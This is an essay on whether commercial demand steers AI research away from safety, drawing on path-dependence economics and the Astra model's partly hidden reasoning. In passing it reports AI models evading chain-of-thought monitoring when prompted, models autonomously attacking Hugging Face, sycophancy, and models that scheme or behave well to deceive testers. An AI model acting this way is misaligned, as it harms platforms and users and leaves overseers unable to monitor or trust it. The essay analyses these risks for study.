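# Does commercial demand steer AI research away from safety-relevant directions?

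## The question and the terms it needs

Over the past decade or so, much of the leading research in artificial intelligence has moved from universities to companies that sell AI. Some people who study the field argue that, as a result, commercial demand, meaning what customers and investors will pay for, now determines which methods researchers develop, at the expense of methods that would be easier to make safe. Researchers, governments or the public might have spent the same money differently.

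For example, in September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was about to release a model called Astra. Like other recent models, Astra works through hard problems partly by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which developers monitor for signs of misbehavior. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth, a design that passes internal data through the same layers of the network several times before any text appears. Astra therefore does some of its reasoning without writing it out. The design is attractive because it lowers costs. Kahn cites studies in which such designs matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and business customers were complaining about their AI bills at the time. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself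 than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

The example is ambiguous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stays legible. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself hide written reasoning. He said a model that does more work internally may need to write less, but making the model bigger would have the same effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports mixed results. Astra-class models could evade monitoring when testers told them to try, yet Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Kahn also mentions that rivals find it harder to copy a model whose reasoning they cannot read, which is a commercial motive unrelated to customers. His report does not establish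 that complaints about bills led OpenAI to the design. Customers may like a method that was chosen for other reasons, and much of the evidence on the wider question also fails to show that demand caused the choice.

### Four links

The claim is really a chain of four smaller claims:

1. Companies control the means of research.
2. Companies choose research directions according to commercial demand.
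3. The methods they favour are worse for safety than the available alternatives.
4. The choice is hard to reverse.

The claim fails if any of its four links is false, so finding each link plausible is not enough reason to believe the whole claim. Someone who gave each link an 80% chance and treated the four as independent should give the whole chain only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The right figure could be higher, since the links are probably not independent: a company that controls most of the computing power may also find it easier to entrench its own choices.

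On control, MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises an article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. They worry that public-interest alternatives to commercial tools may become scarce. If universities or governments could still develop a rival method at full scale, customers would influence companies' products but not the direction of the whole field.

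A company's control over its research does not show why it chooses a particular direction. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list three incentives for a company to do safety research: reputation, regulation, and the chance that the work makes its products more useful. Regulation is not a form of customer demand. They also note that the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all partly motivated by reducing large-scale AI risks, but they leave company values out of their analysis because nobody knows how those values affect research priorities. A laboratory might well pick a method because its scientists believe in it.

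The comparison with alternatives looks like the hardest part to establish, because it requires naming a method that existed at the time, was safer, and would have worked about as well. One candidate is what Delaney and colleagues call safety by design, which means trying to build intrinsically safe systems, for example with formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. Only 2 of the 80 company safety papers they collected fell into this category. Companies may neglect the approach because it does not sell or because no one has made it work, and the low count fits both explanations equally well.

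Whether a bad direction can be reversed also matters. Economists call it lock-in when a technology keeps its lead because switching would cost more than any single user or firm would gain. They disagree about how often lock-in leaves people with a worse option. When switching costs little, a bad direction lasts only until someone notices it.

### Three positions

People who think demand steers research away from safety usually start from competition. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Dziuda, of the University of Chicago, and coauthors, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share into speed, and harm becomes more likely. Competition may keep a firm from slowing down even if it would prefer a slower race. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways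 Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, make the more general claim that profit depends more directly on capability than on restraint, but they take this as a premise, and their own data concern co-authorship. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, add that companies have a motive not to publish research on their own products' faults, since the findings may drive away customers or attract regulators.

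The opposite view is that demand rewards safety, because unreliable systems do not sell. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. An executive at the software firm Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But according to the same article, Claude wins business largely by doing better at tasks such as coding, so Anthropic's sales alone do not show how much buyers pay for safety. The effect of demand also depends on who the buyer is. Amodei argues that makers of consumer products tend to compete for attention, which rewards making the products addictive. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei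 can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that talking about safety reassures engineers, investors and business buyers but may put off the general public, much as airlines learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertising.

A third group thinks who pays matters much less than either side supposes, because scale drives the field. Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning* recounts how Amodei, while at OpenAI, helped discover the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, without new algorithms. If the returns to scale are that strong, a ministry with the same budget would probably have built much the same thing. But developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an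 assessment by more than 100 experts, and it is unclear who would spend that much without expecting revenue. Bengio and colleagues also find that since early 2025 gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the main training run, which arguably leaves more room for choice than a focus on scale suggests. Amodei does not fit neatly into one camp, since Time reports that he worries scale combined with market incentives could undermine safety.

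### How developers build and train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights store what the model has learned. The architecture is the network's design, meaning which operations it performs and how information flows between them. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. Its central mechanism, called attention, gives more influence to the earlier parts of a text that are most relevant to the part being processed.

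Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and have it predict each next token. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular style of behaviour. Engineers don't write the rules the model ends up following. "We grow them more than we build them," Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, which is why they are hard to control.

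Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The most relevant technique here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made models far more helpful to users. Delaney and colleagues use it as an example of their claim that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Training for high ratings can also cause problems. Strauss and colleagues list sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the side effects that alignment research has overlooked.

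Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. RLHF is one method for doing this. Checking whether it worked is a separate problem, and there are broadly two ways to check more than a model's final answers. One relies on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In a standard transformer, each new piece of that text goes back through all the layers to help produce the next piece, so much of the work passes through words that people can read. Monitorability, which the critics of Astra's design feared losing, is how well people can judge a model's behaviour and aims from this text.

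The other way is interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained model in terms people can understand. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish older work, which might show the parts of an input that most affected the output, from mechanistic interpretability, which aims at a fuller causal account of the computation. The case for interpretability is that watching a model's behaviour may not be enough, particularly if the model could behave well to deceive its testers.

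### What counts as safety research

To tell whether commercial demand draws research away from AI safety, we have to decide what counts as safety research, and researchers disagree about that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what makes a topic AI safety. They argue for the broadest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, likewise finds research on a wide range of risks and disputes equating safety with existential risk. Bengio and colleagues have instead narrowed the scope of their report. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability.

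The choice of definition changes the numbers a lot. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva criticises the narrow definition of safety in AI companies' own risk policies, but uses it for the count to measure what it leaves out. Some of the resulting categories look odd to an outsider, since an attack that extracts private data from a language model counts as safety, while a training method that preserves privacy counts as ethics. Silva's count found 2,182 safety papers and about twice as many ethics papers (4,226). Roytburg and Miller, who covered an overlapping set of conferences over roughly the same years, counted robustness and explainability as safety. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Some of the difference comes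 from the choice of conferences, but much of it comes from the definitions.

Silva's data alone could support three different accounts of how demand affects research. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a commercial boom crowds safety out. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with keeping untrusted models under control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That count probably understates the work, because Silva's collection leaves out preprints and company reports, including tests that companies publish only on their own websites.

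A workable definition of safety-relevant research, for judging the effect of demand, is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend or to let people understand, check and correct them. This includes much research on bias, but it also groups together kinds of work that customers have quite different reasons to pay for.

A biased system often harms someone other than its buyer. When a bank buys software to screen loans, for example, the applicants suffer from its mistakes. Economists call such a harm an externality, and buyers have little reason of their own to pay to remove it. Strauss and colleagues found that, among the companies and universities they studied, only academics still gave attention to research on ethics and bias. With misuse, the buyer shares some of the danger. Kahn's 2025 article reports that many business customers consider Claude harder to push into revealing company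 secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A firm will pay to protect its secrets, and if the same safeguards also block the bioweapon instructions, the public gets that protection without paying for it.

Loss of human control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is the least settled case. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies had little commercial reason to work on such dangers until July 2026, when OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the post, the incentive is now much stronger but still doesn't extend to more ambitious research with more distant benefits. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that recommends revenue as a check on whether safety work is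 useful, concedes that some critical work is difficult to support commercially. Another LessWrong writer, ceselder, gives the examples of mechanistic interpretability and preventing scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. The first example is doubtful, because interpretability made up 24% of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. Either it benefits companies commercially in some indirect way, perhaps through reputation, or they fund it for reasons other than sales.

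## Path-dependence theory and the dispute over it

Customers' influence on AI research would matter much less if researchers could easily change direction later. Economists call a process path-dependent if its long-run outcome depends on the order of early events. Since the 1980s they have argued about whether path dependence leaves markets stuck with inferior technologies, mainly using typewriters and video recorders as examples.

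### The QWERTY keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still spells QWERTYUIOP when computers don't require it. He traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The machine's typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result, and jammed when the typist hit keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics finished the layout.

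QWERTY's early lead was small, with little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s by David's estimate. Rival designs soon did away with typebars, which could jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

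David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first taught on Remington's keyboard. From then on, he argues, three conditions worked together. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system have to fit each other, so a typewriter was of little use to an office whose typists knew a different layout. The second was increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists slightly more reason to learn QWERTY, and every typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy the machine. The third was that the investment was hard to reverse. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, but retraining typists was expensive, so it made sense to fit the machines to the typists. Employers also had little reason to retrain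 anyone, since a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

All three conditions have rough counterparts in AI. Models, chips and software have to fit each other, which is a form of technical interrelatedness. One example is the "hardware lottery", in which a method wins because it suits the chips people already have. Engineers get better at a design by using it, and a company that has spent years tuning its tools to one architecture would lose much of that work by switching.

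David concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into "the wrong system". His evidence that it was wrong came largely from US Navy experiments in the 1940s. The Navy retrained typists on a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932, and reportedly recovered the cost within ten days of full-time work. Critics later focused on this evidence.

David also modelled the idea mathematically with an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour, so if the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two thirds. The colours stand for keyboards and the draws for typists choosing which one to learn. In this simple urn, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws. Arthur and colleagues proved that under stronger feedback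 one colour's share approaches 100%, although nobody can predict which.

When a coin is tossed repeatedly, the share of heads approaches a half whatever the first ten tosses were. Mathematicians call a process ergodic if its early history eventually stops affecting its behaviour. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) defines a path-dependent process as a non-ergodic one, whose long-run probability distribution depends on its own history. The definition does not require the outcome to be bad.

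### How a preference becomes a monopoly

The economist W. Brian Arthur wrote the standard model of technologies that compete under increasing returns. He set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in a 1989 article that has over 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Their old equipment has worn out, so they cannot wait. They choose technology A or B according to their own tastes and how many people already use each one, and they keep what they choose.

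In a hypothetical example, people of type R get a payoff of 10 + 0.5n from technology A and 8 + 0.5n from technology B, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. People of type S get 8 + 0.5n from A and 10 + 0.5n from B. When the two technologies are equally popular, type R prefers A and type S prefers B.

At first everyone follows their own taste. But suppose A gets five adopters ahead. Those five extra users add 2.5 to A's payoff, which more than makes up for the 2 points by which a type S person prefers B. From then on both types choose A, its lead grows with every arrival, and B gets no more users. A lead of five for B has the same effect in reverse. If the two types arrive equally often, each technology wins half the time, and one of them gets its lead of five after 25 adopters on average. (This assumes that people who are indifferent stay with their own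 favourite. If they toss a coin instead, it takes about 20.)

Reversing A's lead soon becomes expensive. When A is five adopters ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would bring a type S adopter back to B. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy must exceed 48 for type S and 52 for type R. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt adoption towards it at the outset, although he warns that governments may struggle to predict how good a technology will eventually become.

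So far only the order of arrival decides who wins, and that is the kind of accident most people associate with path dependence. But the types need not be equally common. Suppose 60% of adopters are type R. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, gives the general formula, which for these numbers becomes:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)⁵) ≈ 88%

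A three-to-two majority of buyers thus gives A odds of nearly eight to one of taking the whole market. A steady imbalance in demand is enough to produce these odds, without anyone making a mistake or anything strange happening early on.

The result also depends on how strong the feedback is. Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed the field, reprints a version of Arthur's payoffs in which each earlier adopter adds only about 0.1 to a technology's value. A technology then needs a lead of 21 adopters to lock everyone in. The table shows technology A's chance of winning in each case.

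| Share of adopters who prefer A | Strong feedback (lead of 5) | Weak feedback (lead of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 55% | 70% |
| 55% | 73% | 99% |
| 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |

When feedback is weak, the option most adopters prefer is more likely to win, just as a larger poll is more likely to find the true majority. An early lead gained by chance matters more when feedback is strong. If 60% of adopters prefer B, A has a 12% chance of winning from an even start, but a 43% chance if it happens to start three adopters ahead. History and demand can both affect the outcome in the same market, and someone who sees only the winner cannot tell how much each contributed.

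In the model, feedback explains why a method stays dominant, and the mix of buyers helps explain which method it is. People often conflate these two claims when discussing AI. If most early adopters had been public laboratories that preferred a different method, the same feedback could have entrenched that method instead. But if both types of adopter had preferred A from the start, perhaps because it gained more from scale, A would have won whatever the mix. Those who think it hardly matters who pays take this second view. The model does not show which situation applies to AI, and its percentages do not apply either, because a few large companies that watch each other closely make most of the important choices in AI, whereas Arthur's adopters are numerous and arrive at random.

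### Three degrees of path dependence

The best-known critics of David and Arthur are the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argued that writers on the subject mix up three different claims. They illustrated the difference with the victory of VHS over Betamax, a rival video recorder format of the 1970s.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. Suppose VHS and Betamax were equally good and VHS won by chance. This would be first-degree path dependence, because early choices had lasting effects but nobody lost anything. It would be second-degree if Betamax later proved better but nobody could have known that when buyers were choosing. People might regret the outcome, but they made no avoidable mistake. It would be third-degree if people knew or could have known that Betamax was better and there was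 a feasible way to get it, but they still ended up with VHS. A plainer name for the third degree is remediable lock-in.

They argue that only remediable lock-in challenges the ordinary economic view that markets tend to find efficient outcomes. They accuse the other side of misleading readers by showing that early events had lasting effects, which is easy, and leaving the impression that the market made a correctable error, which is much harder to show.

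The middle category can still involve large losses. Over half of the world's railway routes use a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson had worked with it on a mining tramway near Newcastle. According to Puffert, many railway engineers today would choose something wider if they could start again. Other early builders chose different widths, which has been even more costly. Spain's tracks are wider than those of France, and Spain has not converted them because doing so would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert blames the builders' inability to foresee how networks would grow, and finds no market failure. AI developers could similarly settle on the architecture that turns out to be hardest to make safe. If nobody could have known this in advance, no one would be at fault, but people would still have to live with the result.

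Arthur had suggested that electric cars might have been the better choice around 1900, because a century of investment would have improved their batteries. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that nobody can prove or refute this, since it depends on what people would have learned from research they never did. The same objection applies to a common argument in debates about AI, that a neglected method would have caught up with enough money. The objection seems too strong as a general rule, since small experiments can give some idea of how a method improves with investment. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a lack of investment is not by itself evidence of lost potential.

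### How an owner could rescue the better technology

Arthur used a second example to show that a market can lock in to a worse technology. In it, everyone has the same tastes, and the payoff from each technology depends on how many people have already adopted it.

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
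| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A or 4 from B, and therefore chooses A. Later adopters have even more reason to choose A, because B still has no users and offers only 4. But if each successive payoff goes to ten people, a hundred adopters of B would get 1,750 in total, against 1,450 for a hundred adopters of A. Short-sighted choices leave the group 300 worse off, again without any accident.

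Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the lock-in is remediable only under an odd pattern of ignorance. Adopters must see only their own immediate payoff, while someone else knows enough to see that B is better but fails to profit from it. If nobody knows the table, the lock-in can't be remedied, and anyone who does know it can make money by steering people to B.

They consider two ways to read the table. In one, early adopters also gain when others join later, as they would with a telephone network. If everyone knows the table and expects more than thirty adopters, they can all choose B and do well. But everyone choosing A would be equally stable, because a person who switched to B alone would get 4. To settle on B, people would need to know the table and trust that others will act on it.

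In the other reading, which Arthur told them he had intended, early adopters never share in the later gains. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that anyone who knew the table would then want to go last, so something else must get adoption started. Arthur's working paper had avoided the problem by assuming that people's old equipment forces them to choose. Liebowitz and Margolis instead propose ownership, comparing the two technologies to two towns where firms benefit from being near each other. Someone who owns the land in the better town can offer the first firms cheap leases and charge higher rents once the town fills up.

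A patent can do the same job for a technology. With the payoffs in the table, the owner of B could pay the first ten adopters slightly more than 6 each and the next ten slightly more than 3 each, at a total cost of about 90. The third group of ten would be roughly indifferent. The remaining seventy would get so much more from B than from an unused A that the owner could charge them up to 840 between them. If A has an owner too, that owner can also offer subsidies, but can afford to spend only 1,450 in total against 1,750 for B. (Liebowitz and Margolis give the second figure as 2,090, which does not match the payoffs in the table, but B's owner wins either way.)

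This is a good argument when the owner can foresee the later payoffs, raise enough money to cover the early losses, and keep rivals from copying the technology. Arthur deliberately assumed instead that technologies were open to everyone, and he noted that patents and trade secrets break that assumption. So the disagreement is largely about which real technologies resemble his model. AI includes both owned and open technologies. Companies own their trained models and can sell access below cost to win early users. But researchers have published many of the underlying methods, including the transformer, and a company that paid to develop a safer method and then published it would share the benefit with its competitors.

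### What the two famous cases show

Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened David's evidence on QWERTY. As Puffert recounts, their 1990 paper showed that the claims of dramatic gains from Dvorak's keyboard came from dubious experiments. The experiments they trusted more suggested that retraining a QWERTY typist would never be worth the cost, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, gave Puffert a higher estimate of about 10%. Puffert still accepts that staying with QWERTY is not a market failure, because switching would cost more than it gained.

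Their case against David's account of how QWERTY won was weaker. They argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists themselves, which would have let every layout compete equally, but they offered no evidence that makers did so in the years that mattered. They inferred from the fierce competition between manufacturers that QWERTY must have been the most effective system. Puffert finds this plausible but notes that the supply of trained typists would also explain QWERTY's success. David can therefore still make the modest claim that people ended up with a slightly worse keyboard for historical reasons, but the evidence doesn't support the costly mistake that made the story famous.

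The video recorder case supported the critics more strongly. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 with cassettes that could hold one hour. It had made the cassette the size of a paperback because it thought buyers would want to carry it around. JVC and its parent company Matsushita, which backed VHS, chose a larger cassette that held two hours, enough for a whole film. When Sony reached two hours, the American company RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game, and Matsushita had a four-hour model working six weeks later. RCA started selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, about two years after Betamax's launch, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

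Liebowitz and Margolis cite a review of tests by *Consumer Reports*, which rated the VHS picture better twice, rated the Betamax picture better once, and found no difference once. These results don't support the popular memory of Betamax as the format with the sharper picture. The one clear difference was playing time, and buyers preferred VHS on that. The market also abandoned Betamax despite its two-year head start, which should be very difficult if early leads are decisive.

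Feedback still seems to have played a part. Puffert describes work by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. JVC had also shared its format with several large competitors, and the VHS group had built up manufacturing capacity quickly. The film rental market, which Arthur had thought decisive, came too late to explain VHS's early lead but helps explain why Sony eventually gave up. So buyers' preferences, company strategy and feedback all helped VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the winner was not worse for buyers, but they did not show that history had no influence.

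The case is also a limited guide to AI safety. Buyers noticed when a tape ran out before the end of a game, and they could choose a longer one. Format owners competed over playing time because the people who paid for it also benefited from it.

### David's reply

David thinks the critics' objection is misdirected, because path dependence describes how a process unfolds, while a market failure is a bad result, in which voluntary trade leaves people worse off than they could be. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, he writes that path dependence is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for market failure. A factory that pollutes a river can cause a market failure without any path dependence. In one of Arthur's examples, drivers on an island with no traffic rules gradually settle on one side of the road. Chance may decide which side, and everyone then has to stick to it,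 but nobody is worse off if the two sides are equally good.

David also regards the critics' strongest category, remediable lock-in, as nearly empty by definition. As he reads it, the category requires that everyone could gain by moving to the alternative even after paying all the costs of negotiating and organising the move. Rational people in that position would move, so the scarcity of examples proves little. In more realistic cases, the costs of moving keep people where they are. Liebowitz and Margolis treat such costs like any others and conclude that an outcome is efficient if leaving it would cost more than it gains. David answers that a different choice at the beginning might have avoided those costs altogether.

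David's main objection is that the critics compare end states when they should compare whole paths. Even if QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak on a modern computer, the comparison might be different for the decades in which people typed on manual machines. People also spend a great deal on patches, workarounds and retraining to make a poor choice tolerable. Economists usually count this spending as useful investment, but David would add it to the cost of the original choice. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, gives the example of the millennium bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, and he cites an estimate of $300 billion for repairing them before 2000. At each stage a repair looked cheaper than starting again, so comparing the options at any single moment would not have revealed a problem.

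In the same essay, David answers the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists would not already have changed keyboards if a better one existed. He says this confuses what is profitable for one firm, in a world that history has already shaped, with what would have been best for everyone. He also objects to assuming, until someone proves otherwise, that markets come close to the best outcome. Once there is evidence of strong feedback, he says, economic theory no longer supports that assumption, and its defenders should have to prove it.

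David is right that looking at a single moment can miss much of the harm. But his standard also makes harm harder to establish, because comparing whole paths means working out a history that never happened, which he admits is a formidable task. When neither side can do it, shifting the burden of proof does not settle the dispute. David had also raised the question of efficiency himself before his critics did, when he wrote in 1985 of "the wrong system". Puffert thinks that remark played only a minor part in the argument, but it is what many readers remembered.

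David's policy advice depends less on how this dispute is resolved. He would rather governments delay commitments that are hard to undo than pick winning technologies. They would fund better information in the meantime, and wait only if that information is worth the delay. Waiting can make sense even where lock-in would be nobody's fault, because people can learn what they could not have known at the start.

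### When the harm falls on outsiders

The ownership remedy has a more basic weakness for safety. An owner subsidises early users in order to charge later ones, but can charge them only for what they themselves value. If the technology also protects people who don't buy it, the owner earns nothing from that protection, which is an externality in the sense used earlier.

A hypothetical change to Arthur's table shows what can go wrong. Technology A stays, but a safer technology, C, replaces B. C is worth 13 to each user, however many others use it, and harms nobody, while each use of A does 5 worth of harm to outsiders. With a hundred users, A is worth 1,450 to them but does 500 worth of harm to outsiders, which leaves society with 950. C is worth 1,300, so society would be better off with C by 350.

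If nobody owned either technology, short-sighted buyers would choose C straight away, because it is worth 13 to them, while A is worth only 10 to its first adopter. But the owner of A, who can see further ahead, can pay the first thirty users about 60 in total to adopt A and later charge the last sixty up to 210. The owner of C cannot match this, because the extra value of C goes to people who are not customers. The same mechanism that led the market to the better technology in Liebowitz and Margolis's example leads it to the worse one here. Foresight and ownership lead the market to whatever buyers value most, which is the right result only if buyers bear most of the consequences.

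Puffert describes a real case of this kind, from work by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby on farming. Some farmers control pests partly with insects that eat them. Pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field kills these helpful insects too, so one farmer's choice can ruin another's method. All the farms in an area would have to change together, and where there are many, the cost of persuading everyone is often too high. The company that sells the pesticide does not pay for the neighbour's loss.

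Britain's coal wagons are another case in which private and social gains differed. The country's railways kept using small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and brought society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, regulations obliged the railways to carry these wagons or compensate the owners, and most of the savings would appear only once a large share of the old wagons had been replaced. The railways' own return was therefore too low to justify the change, which came only after the government nationalised the coal and rail industries. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, although Scott found that few coal users benefited. Puffert thinks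 the case may be an example of remediable lock-in but notes that Scott did not count the cost of changing the regulations.

A possible answer is Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that people who would benefit from an improvement, and know it, will be willing to pay for it. In principle the outsiders could pool their money and pay companies to use C. This might work for a few neighbouring farms, but it is much less likely to work for a danger from AI spread over billions of people, many of whom do not know about it and some of whom are not yet born. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that organising so many people has a real cost, so the outcome is still the best available. But that would show only that private bargaining cannot fix the problem. David points out that the economist Oliver Williamson, from whom Liebowitz and Margolis took the idea of remediability, distinguished private remedies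 from public ones. A government can tax a harmful technology, make its owner liable for damage, or forbid it, without first getting every outsider to contribute.

In practice, the objection is weaker where the same safeguards protect both buyers and the public. Laws and reputational damage also make the owner bear part of the outsiders' loss. In the example, if A's owner had to bear even 2 of the 5 points of harm from every use, A's advantage of 150 would become a disadvantage of 50, and C would win. Commercial incentives can therefore produce the safer choice without reflecting all the harm, as long as they reflect enough of it to outweigh whatever else buyers like about the riskier technology.

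### What a claim about AI would have to show

Anyone who claims that commercial demand locked AI into an unsafe method, and that this was avoidable, first needs to identify a particular moment when the field could have gone another way. David asks for evidence that there were several workable paths, and that people who took one would not soon have drifted back to the others. For AI, this means naming a rival method, such as systems with formal proofs of safe behaviour, and showing that it could have done similar work with the same funding. Cowan's argument that nuclear engineers settled too early on one reactor design depends on a similar judgement about designs that were less developed.

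The claim also depends on what people knew at the time. It is hard to see how anyone in 2017 could have known whether the transformer would be easier or harder to make safe than its rivals. If no one could, the result may be regrettable, but it is not remediable lock-in in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. The dispute over Astra differs because experts warned about recurrent depth before the model came out, and a more readable alternative was already in wide use.

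Long dominance would not be enough to show lock-in, because companies also keep a method when it is the best they have. There would have to be evidence that they keep it even though they would prefer to switch together, for example because no company can afford the switching costs unless its competitors bear them too. Recurrent depth may be too new to be locked in. A company could still return to the standard design in its next model, unless its customers had come to depend on the lower price.

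Commercial demand then has to be the reason for the choice. In Arthur's model, this means a different mix of adopters would probably have led to a different winner. Evidence could come from governments or universities that had comparable resources and chose differently. If they would have chosen the same method, feedback might still have entrenched it, but commercial demand would not explain the choice.

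Finally, Liebowitz and Margolis would want a specific remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including administration, and those benefits should include the safety of people who buy nothing. One candidate is a rule requiring models to reason in readable text. If recurrent designs match the performance of standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, the rule would make developers use two to ten times as much for the same performance. Its supporters would have to show that being able to read the reasoning is worth the extra computing power.

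## Economic models of profit, research direction and safety effort

David and Arthur modelled how people choose between technologies that already exist. Other economists study which technologies companies try to invent. They have traditionally worried that companies do too little research, because competitors and customers get much of the benefit from a discovery. But companies can also do plenty of research of the wrong kind, and Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, give two reasons. Companies race for easy projects that are worth less, and they work on difficult inventions when these let them keep a larger share of the value created. Safety research could be neglected for both reasons if it is slow and mostly protects people who aren't customers.

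### A company choosing between two projects

Suppose a company can develop either of two AI systems at the same cost. Customers would value the quick system at $100 million if nothing went wrong, but it has a 10% chance of a failure that does $300 million of damage. They would value the careful system at only $90 million, but its chance of the same failure is 1%. For simplicity, assume the company can charge customers everything the system is worth to them.

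| $ million | Quick system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to customers if nothing goes wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Average damage from failure | 30 | 3 |
| Revenue if customers bear the damage | 70 | 87 |
| Revenue if outsiders bear the damage | 100 | 90 |

The company earns more from the careful system if failures hurt only customers and the customers know the risks. If failures hurt only outsiders, the company earns $10 million more from the quick system, but society as a whole is $17 million worse off.

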